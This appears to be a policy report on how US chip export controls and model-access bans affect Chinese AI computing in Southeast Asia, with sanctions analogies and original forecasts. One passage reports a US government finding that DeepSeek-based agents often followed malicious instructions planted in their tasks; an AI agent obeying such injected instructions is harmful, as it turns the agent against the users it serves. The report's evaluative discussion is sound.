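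| Tests and incidents | No | Abuse of its own service | Little outside the EU | Their own tests of released models | Their own tests of released models |

Outsiders know least about training runs. Cloud providers could tell them more without reading any customer's data, because training keeps thousands of chips near full load for weeks, while the load from people using a model rises and falls with the time of day. But few providers are required to report what they notice.

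Testing depends much less on where the chips are, since anyone can download a model with published weights. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Such tests don't show what a developer is training next or what incidents it has kept quiet. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models sold in Europe, including Chinese developers, to report serious incidents, but it does not cover models that a developer uses only in its home country.

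### How a licence creates a record

Suppose a Singapore cloud company wants 5,000 Blackwell chips for a Chinese tenant. Under the November 2026 rule, the seller must identify the tenant, and the cloud company must ask the tenant about its ultimate parent. The answers go into a licence application, which gives BIS a name, a site and a chip count that it can check by inspection and compare with the next application.

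BIS requires more from applicants when the chips are going to China itself. Its January 2026 policy on H200s requires them to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose parent companies are. BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year, but one application could cover tens of thousands of chips. The policy requires tests of the chips but not of the models that Chinese companies build with them.

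These files record who uses the chips but contain little about what those users train. They can also miss a customer that splits its work among several operators. If four unconnected operators each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer, each stays below the November threshold, but the developer has 44 million TPP, nearly four times that threshold. It could not easily train one large model across the four sites, but it could run experiments or serve users on them.

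BIS did not mention learning what developers build when it announced the November rule, so licensing officers have no instruction to approve a tenant just to monitor it. Morrison Foerster notes that the exemption for American-owned buyers depends on reports from the seller, so the most regular records may concern companies that US officials could already question.

### How exclusion removes records

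A tenant that loses its servers in Johor still needs computing power. It may go to a smaller operator, use a front company, buy Chinese chips or do without. The old operator then stops billing the tenant and logging its use. A new supplier in China may keep equally good records, but foreign officials cannot demand them.

Customers that stay abroad also have more reason to keep quiet about the chips they use. DeepSeek reported the chips and hours it took to train V3 in a public paper, and outsiders have used those figures to estimate training costs. A developer that published the same details about restricted chips today could give investigators evidence against its supplier. Outsiders may also learn less when operators drop lawful Chinese tenants out of caution, because those tenants may move somewhere less open.

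### An example with 100 units

Suppose Chinese developers use 100 units of computing in third countries. Before the rule, operators know the real user of 90 units, and smuggling or false names hide the other 10. No government has records on any of the 100 units. The table compares two ways BIS might then apply the rule. All the figures are invented.

| | Before the rule | Lenient licensing | Strict licensing |
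|---|---|---|---|
| On file with BIS | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Known only to the operator | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Moved to suppliers in China | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| Hidden | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Given up | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The number of units that somebody outside China could trace falls from 90 to 60 under lenient licensing and to 20 under strict licensing. But an operator's knowledge helps only if officials ask for it. Let *v* be the share of operator-known units whose users officials would identify. Before the rule, they would identify the users of 90*v* units. Under lenient licensing they would identify the users of 50 + 10*v* units, which is more than before if *v* is below 62.5 per cent. Under strict licensing they would identify the users of 10 + 10*v* units, which is more than before only if *v* is below 12.5 per cent.

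Malaysia did not require data centres to disclose their end users, so *v* was probably low there, which favours the rule. False statements in the files weaken the case for it. If only 80 per cent of the licensed units had an accurate file, lenient licensing would improve the view of AI development abroad only if *v* were below 50 per cent.

These sums describe what BIS can see. An outside evaluator who doesn't see licence files learns nothing from the 50 units on file, and loses whatever information tender documents and press reports used to provide about the units that moved or were hidden.

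### Lending that moved out of reach

Nobody has measured such a shift for AI computing. The nearest measurement comes from bank lending to Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014. The United States and the EU put restrictions on new Western credit to a small group of large Russian firms, mostly in energy and finance. Banks could still lawfully lend to nearly all other Russian firms until 2022.

*Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025) calculates how much foreign lending to Russia remained within reach of the United States and its allies. It counts all loans from American banks and banks based in other sanctioning countries, but only dollar loans from other banks, so it excludes a euro loan from a Chinese bank. Dollar loans count because the payments normally pass through American correspondent banks, which US officials can question.

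This share fell from 97 per cent in 2013 to 74 per cent in 2021, and to about 61 per cent in 2024, according to a chart in the June 2026 version by Garofalo and colleagues. Before 2014, most of the control came from dollar lending by banks outside the United States. The dollar's share of lending to Russia then fell from about 65 to 25 per cent, while the euro's rose from about 20 to 45 per cent. The controlled share fell less than the dollar's because many of the new euro loans came from banks in allied countries.

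The move to euros came entirely from Russian firms that nobody had sanctioned, so evasion does not explain it. Garofalo and colleagues looked for the cause in confidential Bank of England data on foreign lending by all banks operating in Britain, including those from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Banks with parents in sanctioning countries cut their lending to Russia by about half relative to the others, though that estimate is imprecise. Both groups moved away from the dollar, with no statistically significant difference between them. Using the dollar therefore seems to have been risky in itself, whatever the bank's home country.

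Moscow was also encouraging companies to use fewer dollars, which could explain part of the shift. But Russian policy cannot directly explain why banks from sanctioning countries that had lent to Russia before the invasion of Crimea also shifted toward euros elsewhere. Compared with other banks, they more than doubled their euro lending relative to their dollar lending in Brazil, India, China and South Africa.

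The 74 per cent figure covers lending that the coalition could in principle oversee, which is more than US officials actually see. German officials can question a German bank about a euro loan, but US officials learn the answer only if the Germans share it. The figure may also exaggerate the loss, because a Chinese bank's euro loan usually involves payments through banks in Europe.

AI chips are much harder to replace than dollars. Garofalo and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between dollar and euro loans of about 3 to 5, well above the 1.8 that Clayton and colleagues assumed for financial services. Similar pressure on chips should therefore shift less business to other suppliers at first. But a borrower that gave up dollars could often borrow euros from an allied bank. No American ally makes a rival to Nvidia's best chips, so a developer that stops using American hardware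 will probably turn to a Chinese supplier, beyond the reach of both the United States and its allies.

### Tankers that switch off their signals

In bank lending, users move to other lawful channels, but in oil shipping some hide their activity. Large ships must broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but tankers carrying sanctioned oil often switch it off.

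In *Charting the Uncharted*, Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025) used more than 330 million ship-tracking (AIS) records from 2017 to 2023 to look for tankers that may be evading oil sanctions. They scored each voyage on calls at sanctioned ports, long signal gaps near those ports or near another ship that had stopped transmitting, and unusual speeds or routes. An algorithm then used these scores and each ship's age, flag, operator and idle time to sort the fleet into two groups each year. The suspicious group averaged 555 tankers, about a quarter of the world's crude oil fleet, and carried an estimated 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month.

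The paper describes these 9.3 million tonnes as nearly half of the world's seaborne crude exports, but that share counts only exports that UN data record as seaborne. They make up 7 per cent of all recorded crude exports. The estimate also assumes that every suspicious tanker sailed full. The algorithm was set to find two groups, so it would have found two in any fleet. The suspicious group's share of the fleet was highest in 2017, before the United States reimposed its oil sanctions on Iran. Some of those ships may just have been old, with small operators and obscure flags.

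Changes in one place over time are better evidence. Suspicious gaps in ships' tracking signals near Venezuela increased sharply in 2019, when the United States sanctioned Venezuela's state oil company.

Some ships send false positions instead of going silent. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) identifies between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that probably did this. Insurers and ports are alarmed when a ship goes silent, but a false track looks normal from far away. Port workers can still see the ship, so local inspectors can catch false positions that remote monitoring misses.

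Observers can also use satellite radar, which the ship does not control. Jung (2026), in *Watching Trade from Space*, used it to measure how much had moved in a port between passes, and trained a model on American and European trade figures to turn those changes into trade estimates. After February 2022, the radar estimates for Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports roughly doubled relative to estimates based on ships' signals. No such gap opened in Russia's Far East. The statistical evidence is borderline, and wartime jamming of satellite navigation may explain some of the missing signals.

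Radar can show that a berth is busy, but not what is crossing it. Jung also found that the model was no better than chance at ranking two ports whose trade differed by less than a factor of 1.6. Satellite images of data centres are similarly limited. An analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, but cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or recommending videos.

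### Malaysia asks for names

US pressure has led at least one government, Malaysia's, to seek records it had not collected. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't even know who are importing these chips". With the list, Malaysia could track shipments in a public registry and check that nobody re-exports the chips to restricted markets.

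Customs officers normally record who imports a shipment, but Malaysia probably has no record of which servers contain controlled chips or which data centre ends up with them. Nvidia and the server makers know part of this, and BIS will learn more from licence applications. US law keeps those applications from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest, so a confidential list seems more likely than a public registry.

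Malaysia also lacked official information about the rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that in mid-November the government was still waiting for official notice of the requirements from Washington before notifying data centres. BIS has warned that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, and a government without buyers' names will find it hard to prove that it isn't tolerating evasion.

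### Checks by cloud providers

Know-your-customer rules require a company to establish who its customers are before serving them, as banks already must. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to do this and to report foreign customers who rented computing to train large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reports would have given officials some of the missing information about training runs. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

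Customers may reasonably object to giving a foreign government identity documents and details of their projects. The researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that such checks apply only above a high threshold of computing, which would exempt almost all ordinary customers. A threshold would not help a large company that fears for its trade secrets. Such a company would more readily accept a report limited to its name, the number of chips and the length of the run than one describing the model.

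The proposal covered American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services. A developer could have avoided having its training runs reported by renting from an independent Thai operator. The November 2026 rule covers that operator because it uses Nvidia chips, but it doesn't require anyone to report a training run.

### Checks built into chips

Officials could check whether a chip has moved by measuring how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, although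 one who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions and argued that a hidden control would give hackers a way in. Other governments might also object to a foreign company recording the location of machines in their hospitals and ministries.

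Supporters can reply that the check needs only the chip's identity and the time of its answer, and does not read the customer's data or switch anything off. Buyers would have to trust that the maker's software works this way, though an independent laboratory could inspect it for them. A host government could also run the server itself. Malaysia would then have its own register of chips, but Washington would have to trust Malaysia to report what it found.

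A chip in Johor would pass a location check even if a developer in Beijing were using it remotely. Location checks therefore help against smuggling but don't stop someone from renting chips under a false name. If buyers disliked the checks enough to choose Chinese hardware, the checks would also cause some of the loss they are meant to prevent.

### If Chinese developers used only Chinese chips

If pressure led countries to switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips, outsiders would lose much of their ability to count those countries' AI chips. Nvidia publishes its revenue, and investigators can use serial numbers to trace its chips to the first buyer. Analysts have to infer Chinese production from memory supplies, factory capacity and leaks, and ChinaTalk's high estimate of China's domestic chip stock is about twice its low estimate. Beijing has also restricted dealings with TechInsights, whose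 teardowns help outsiders identify a chip's maker.

Washington would also lose its bargaining power. It can ask buyers for lists of their remote users because they want American chips, but a company supplied by Huawei has no reason to provide a list.

Outsiders estimate the computing power used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. This would also be harder with Chinese chips, because all three figures may come from the developer. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. Nobody can confirm this from the model's published weights, because they do not record which chips were used.

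Satellite images would still show new buildings and power lines, and evaluators could still test any weights that developers released. Outsiders would lose far more visibility if developers also stopped releasing weights. Evaluators would then have to test models through online services, where a developer can change the model or refuse the account. Chinese officials would still know a good deal, because China requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to file security assessments with its internet regulator, but outsiders would depend on what Beijing chose to share.

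Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to replace those that Chinese companies use abroad, so a complete move is unlikely soon. A developer with a limited supply of Chinese chips would probably use them first for the work it most wanted to keep private. Outsiders could then lose sight of the most sensitive projects while most of the computing stayed in Johor.

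## Estimating responses to chip and model restrictions

How much Chinese computing stays in Johor depends on how data centre operators and their customers respond to the November 2026 rule. Operators with large Chinese tenants have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so nobody can measure the response yet. Forecasts have to rely on evidence from government restrictions on other things.

### What researchers have measured

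The table lists the results that bear most directly on chips. All the export figures concern sales to Russia after February 2022.

| Response | Size | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of companies from sanctioning countries | Banned exports down 29% | India, Mexico, Pakistan, Vietnam | Li and colleagues |
| Domestic firms | Banned exports up 43% | The same four countries | Li and colleagues |
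| American-owned affiliates | Banned exports down 71% | Turkey | Corsetti and colleagues |
| European-owned affiliates | Banned exports up 29% | Turkey | Corsetti and colleagues |
| Exporters in sanctioning countries | Permitted exports down 40% | Sanctioning countries as a group | Cato Institute |
| Lost imports replaced through friendly countries | About half | Russia, to the end of 2023 | Egorov and colleagues |
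| Withdrawal of large banks | Within about three months of the threat | Turkey and China, 2024 | Reuters, BOFIT |
| Later recovery of trade | From −16% in March to +10% in August | Chinese exports to Russia, 2024 | Chinese customs |
| Smuggled computing | About 55% on top of legal purchases and domestic chips | China, to the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

The fall in permitted exports includes the effects of the war itself and of payment problems, so only part of it is overcompliance.

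Nobody seems to have published a general test of how well results from one sanctions case predict those in another. The studies in the table suggest that the direction of a response carries over better than its size. In all five countries studied, affiliates of companies from sanctioning countries held back compared with local firms. But American-owned and European-owned affiliates in Turkey moved in opposite directions on banned goods. The closest test for chips is by Bonnet and colleagues, who found that other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment rose after US controls, much as third-country sales to Russia did. A forecast for rented computing should therefore use wide ranges.

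### How chips differ from other goods

Operators should be more likely to comply because they depend on one chip designer, Nvidia, and one main manufacturer, TSMC. A newly registered trader could supply Russia, but it could not build a large data centre. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one campus in Johor cost US$17.9 billion and uses Nvidia's H100 and B300 chips. The 43 per cent rise in sales by domestic firms is therefore a poor guide to how large operators would respond, though it may be a better guide for small resellers.

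US private equity ownership should also make Southeast Asian data centre operators more likely to comply. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering selling all four. A buyer would pay less for an operator with an unresolved export violation, which gives the current owners a reason to prevent one.

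Washington mostly threatens operators' supply of chips, not their access to American customers. Evidence from the sanctions on Russia suggests that this approach lowers compliance, because firms that bought more from sanctioning countries also sold more banned goods to Russia. The threat should be weakest at sites that have finished buying chips, such as the Johor campus, where Epoch AI projects no further growth.

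Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company, is much more exposed. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that Zankore signed a loan of up to US$3.1 billion in September but has not drawn on it. Its lenders are now asking whether the chips can lawfully enter Indonesia. The report also says an operator that loses a big customer may still have to pay for reserved electricity, construction and interest, which makes existing rentals harder to give up than planned ones.

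Lenders have also moved faster than the large banks did over Russia. Dina reported the export-control clause in the Bridge loan two days after BIS issued the rule.

Remote access lowers compliance because a customer can change the name on an account without moving anything across a border. The rule makes this harder when an operator buys chips. Faisal reports that BIS presumes a seller knows about a forbidden use if the data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership. That presumption does little to stop a front company from renting chips that are already installed. The Remote Access Security Act would do more, since BIS could use it to make cloud providers verify their buyers and end users, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

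China's support for rival suppliers should lower compliance, though probably not by much within a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China. But Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75 per cent below Nvidia's H100. AI chip designers also compete with phone and car companies for limited capacity at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia's H20 chips in South-east Asia after Washington banned their export to China in April 2025.

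China can replace lenders more easily than chips. According to Garcia Herrero, 15 Chinese banks pledged US$18.9 billion, or 64 per cent, of a ByteDance loan that is reportedly for data centres in South-east Asia. Small Chinese banks kept Russian trade going after the large ones withdrew, and Chinese lenders could similarly keep financing some data centres. A borrower with Chinese money would still need Nvidia to sell it the chips.

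Frequent policy reversals also lower compliance, because operators may gain by waiting. In January 2026 Washington approved H200 sales to China, but Chinese customs refused to admit the chips. Beijing then signalled that companies could buy them but should put local hardware first. In March US officials said that none had yet been sold, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The US–China trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, five weeks before the licensing deadline, so an operator might reasonably keep a profitable contract until it knows the outcome of the talks.

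Uncertainty has the opposite effect on new projects. Faisal reports that Singapore loan bankers warned that financing for AI chips in South-east Asia could slow by six to twelve months. This is one of the few published forecasts of the rule's effects.

These differences suggest that large operators will comply more readily than the traders who supplied Russia but less readily than the large banks did. Most of the banks' Russian business was worth very little to them, but a Chinese tenant may provide most of a data centre's income.

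### How much computing is at stake

Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent. The known share exceeds 45 per cent in both Malaysia and Thailand, so the combined known share in Singapore and Indonesia must be below 32 per cent. These figures cover all data centres, including those that host ordinary websites.

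Public information on AI computing is much thinner. The table again counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e.

| Country | Identified AI computing | Examples of projects facing delay |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 584,000 H100e at DayOne's Johor campus; 36,000 B200 chips (90,000 H100e) that ByteDance is deploying | Bridge, Aolani, Digital Halo |
| Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips (about 5,800 H100e) rented to INF Tech | Zankore |
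| Thailand | No comprehensive public count | GMI Cloud |
| Singapore | No comprehensive public count | – |

All the identified clusters use Nvidia chips. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips at the Johor campus. The last four buildings looked nearly finished in April, and Epoch AI inferred from this that they were running by October, so the total could be too high.

Most of South-east Asia's data centre growth has been in Malaysia. The country had more than two-thirds of the capacity under construction in the region's five main growth markets, according to *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (The Star, September 2025).

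Official figures leave it unclear how much data center capacity Malaysia has. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), counts 505 megawatts in operation and 1,313 planned. Epoch AI estimates that the Johor campus alone now has 473 megawatts. According to Mustaffa, the trade minister put the maximum demand of all 117 projects at 23,500 megawatts, about 13 times AMRO's two figures combined. Operators sometimes reserve more electricity than they expect to use, which may explain part of the gap.

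ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies use about 1.03 million H100e abroad is a better starting point. Garcia Herrero reports that about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to South-east Asia, which implies roughly 700,000 H100e there. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that computing rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026. Applying that share to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e, and again assigning two-thirds to South-east Asia, lowers the region's figure to about 430,000. Using ChinaTalk's upper estimate of 1.8 million H100e abroad raises it to 1.2 million.

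The 700,000 figure may be too low. Garcia Herrero says DayOne's ties to China are mainly through ByteDance. If the whole Johor campus served Chinese customers, it alone would account for more than four-fifths of that figure.

Some of this computing falls outside the rule because it runs recommender systems or serves customers below the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Nobody has published the excluded share. If it is 20 per cent, the rule covers about 560,000 H100e.

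### A forecast for November 2027

The forecast below is this report's own calculation, and its inputs are judgements based on the evidence above. It splits the 560,000 H100e according to what happens to the rentals within a year of the rule taking effect.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators apply for a licence | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| BIS approves the application within the year | 20% | 50% | 80% |
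| Unlicensed computing continues in hidden form | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Customers whose rentals end move to Chinese chips | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The middle figure for applications reflects operators' dependence on Nvidia and pressure from lenders. Some operators will not apply because they expect a refusal, hope for a reversal or would rather replace the tenant.

The approval rate is the hardest to judge. BIS says the rule will "undermine the ability" of the companies it covers to train advanced models, which suggests it will refuse many applications. But Washington allows some H200 sales to China and wants the truce to hold, so it may approve customers who mainly run models for users. Delay also lowers the approval rate in this estimate, and G42 waited almost two years for its main licence.

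Hidden use includes renting through front companies, splitting up work to conceal its size and smuggling chips out of the data centre. The high figure is the share of lost imports that Russia replaced. The middle figure is half of that, because large clusters are hard to conceal and operators need further supplies from Nvidia.

In the middle case, 35 per cent of the computing gets a licence (70 per cent of 50 per cent), leaving 65 per cent unlicensed. A quarter of the unlicensed computing, or 16 per cent of the total, continues in secret. Of the remaining 49 per cent, a fifth (10 per cent of the total) moves to Chinese chips and the rest (39 per cent of the total) stops.

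| Outcome by November 2027 | Low | Middle | High | Middle, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed | 10% | 35% | 72% | 196,000 |
| Hidden | 3% | 16% | 45% | 91,000 |
| Moved to Chinese chips | 1% | 10% | 32% | 55,000 |
| Stopped | 8% | 39% | 73% | 218,000 |

The low and high columns show the smallest and largest values for each outcome under any combination of the assumptions, so neither column adds up to 100 per cent. The extremes are unlikely because all the assumptions would have to be far from the middle at once.

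"Stopped" means the rental ends and the customer does not replace it with Chinese chips. The customer may still get computing power elsewhere, for example by renting in the United States or buying H200s. The 55,000 H100e that move to Chinese chips are about 6 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's domestic stock, so the number is plausible. But Chinese chips are scarce, and a company that gets more of them may leave fewer for others. China's total computing power would then rise by less than 55,000 H100e, or not at all.

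Operators may also give up business that needs no licence. The 20 per cent outside the rule amounts to 140,000 H100e. If that business fell by 40 per cent, as permitted exports from sanctioning countries to Russia did, Chinese customers would lose another 56,000 H100e. This estimate is probably too high, because operators have a strong incentive to keep lawful tenants when they are losing others.

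### What would change the forecast most

The next table shows the share of covered rentals that operators end as each assumption is changed in turn, with the others kept at their middle values. The share is 49 per cent when all the assumptions are at their middle values.

| Assumption | Share ended at its low value | Share ended at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 56% | 41% |
| Approvals | 65% | 33% |
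| Hidden use | 59% | 33% |
| Move to Chinese chips | 49% | 49% |

The licence approval rate matters most, so the outcome depends more on licensing officers in Washington than on any choice by an operator in Johor. Sanctions studies are of little help in estimating this rate, because most of the bans they examined offered no similar route to a licence. Hidden use is the second most important factor. The Russian evidence is useful for estimating it, but may overstate how much is possible with large clusters.

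The amounts are less certain than the shares. The rule would cover about 260,000 H100e if the region has 430,000 and 40 per cent are outside the rule, but nearly 1.1 million if the region has 1.2 million and 10 per cent are outside it.

The forecast also leaves out growth. According to Garcia Herrero, the Institute for Progress expected computing rented abroad to rise from 23 to 32 per cent of China's total by 2027. Under the middle assumptions, that share would instead fall to about 18 per cent if nothing else changed. China's own stock and its rentals elsewhere will both change, but the gap between the two forecasts shows how much depends on whether the rule holds. A new American policy that suspended the rule in early 2027 would make most of the calculation obsolete.

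Mustaffa reports a forecast that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never open. The forecast covers data centres that operators have yet to build, so it is not comparable with the 49 per cent in the middle case.

### Data that would correct it within a year

The best correction would be BIS's count of applications and approvals for Chinese tenants, weighted by computing power because one approval for ByteDance could matter more than fifty for small customers. If BIS doesn't publish this, the release of loan money is an indirect sign of approval, since lenders may hold it back until the borrower has its licence.

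AsiaOne reports that lenders are asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian cloud company, needs a licence for a planned South Korean site that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. South Korea is not among the five countries where most buyers need a licence, so an approval there would be better evidence of BIS's attitude to Chinese tenants than an approval for Zankore would be. It would still be a single case, and the exemption for recommender systems might apply to a social media company.

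Garcia Herrero suggests watching cancelled leases, rental prices for AI chips, Malaysia's server imports and whether American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. Rental prices would help to estimate hidden use. In the middle case, operators would need new tenants for about 270,000 H100e, which should lower prices in the region unless demand rises. If operators reported many cancellations but prices and electricity use hardly changed, American companies might have moved in, or the old tenants might have returned under other names. Malaysia could tell which had happened if it required data centres to disclose their customers.

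Customs records for 2027 would provide a separate check on smuggling. A wider gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures for the same server trade would suggest that some chips had gone from the data centres to China.

### A shorter forecast for model access

Providers' compliance is easy to predict, but what their customers do next is uncertain. Anthropic, for example, disabled two models for everyone soon after it received the June 2026 directive.

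Most of the differences between chips and other goods are reversed for models. Customers can choose among several American providers, and they can download Chinese models that are only months behind. The June controls lasted 18 days, so customers had little time to make permanent changes. A threat to cut off model access should therefore be less likely than a threat over chips to make a company drop its Chinese partners.

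Suppose that 100 Chinese-owned companies in South-east Asia pay for American models, and every leading American provider adopts Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers. The table gives another original calculation, which estimates the companies' main source of AI a year later. It assumes that 30 per cent (range 10 to 60) keep access through resellers or false names, and that 85 per cent of the rest (range 70 to 95) switch to Chinese or other open models.

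| Outcome | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model through a reseller or false name | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Chinese or other open model | 28 | 60 | 86 |
| No comparable model | 2 | 10 | 27 |

The result is most sensitive to the reseller assumption. Raising it from 10 to 60 per cent cuts the number of companies that switch from about 77 to 34, while varying the other assumption moves that number only between 49 and 67. The evidence for the reseller assumption is weak, because reports about OpenAI's 2024 block describe how developers got round it but give no figure for how many did. If only one provider imposed the ban, most customers would probably move to another American model, and the table would not apply.

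Providers could improve these figures by publishing how many accounts they close because of Chinese ownership and how many of those customers they later find using resellers. Download counts would be a poor measure of how many customers switch to open models, because one company can download a model many times without using it and another can serve thousands of people from a single copy. Records from companies that host open models would be better, though they would not include anyone who runs a model privately.
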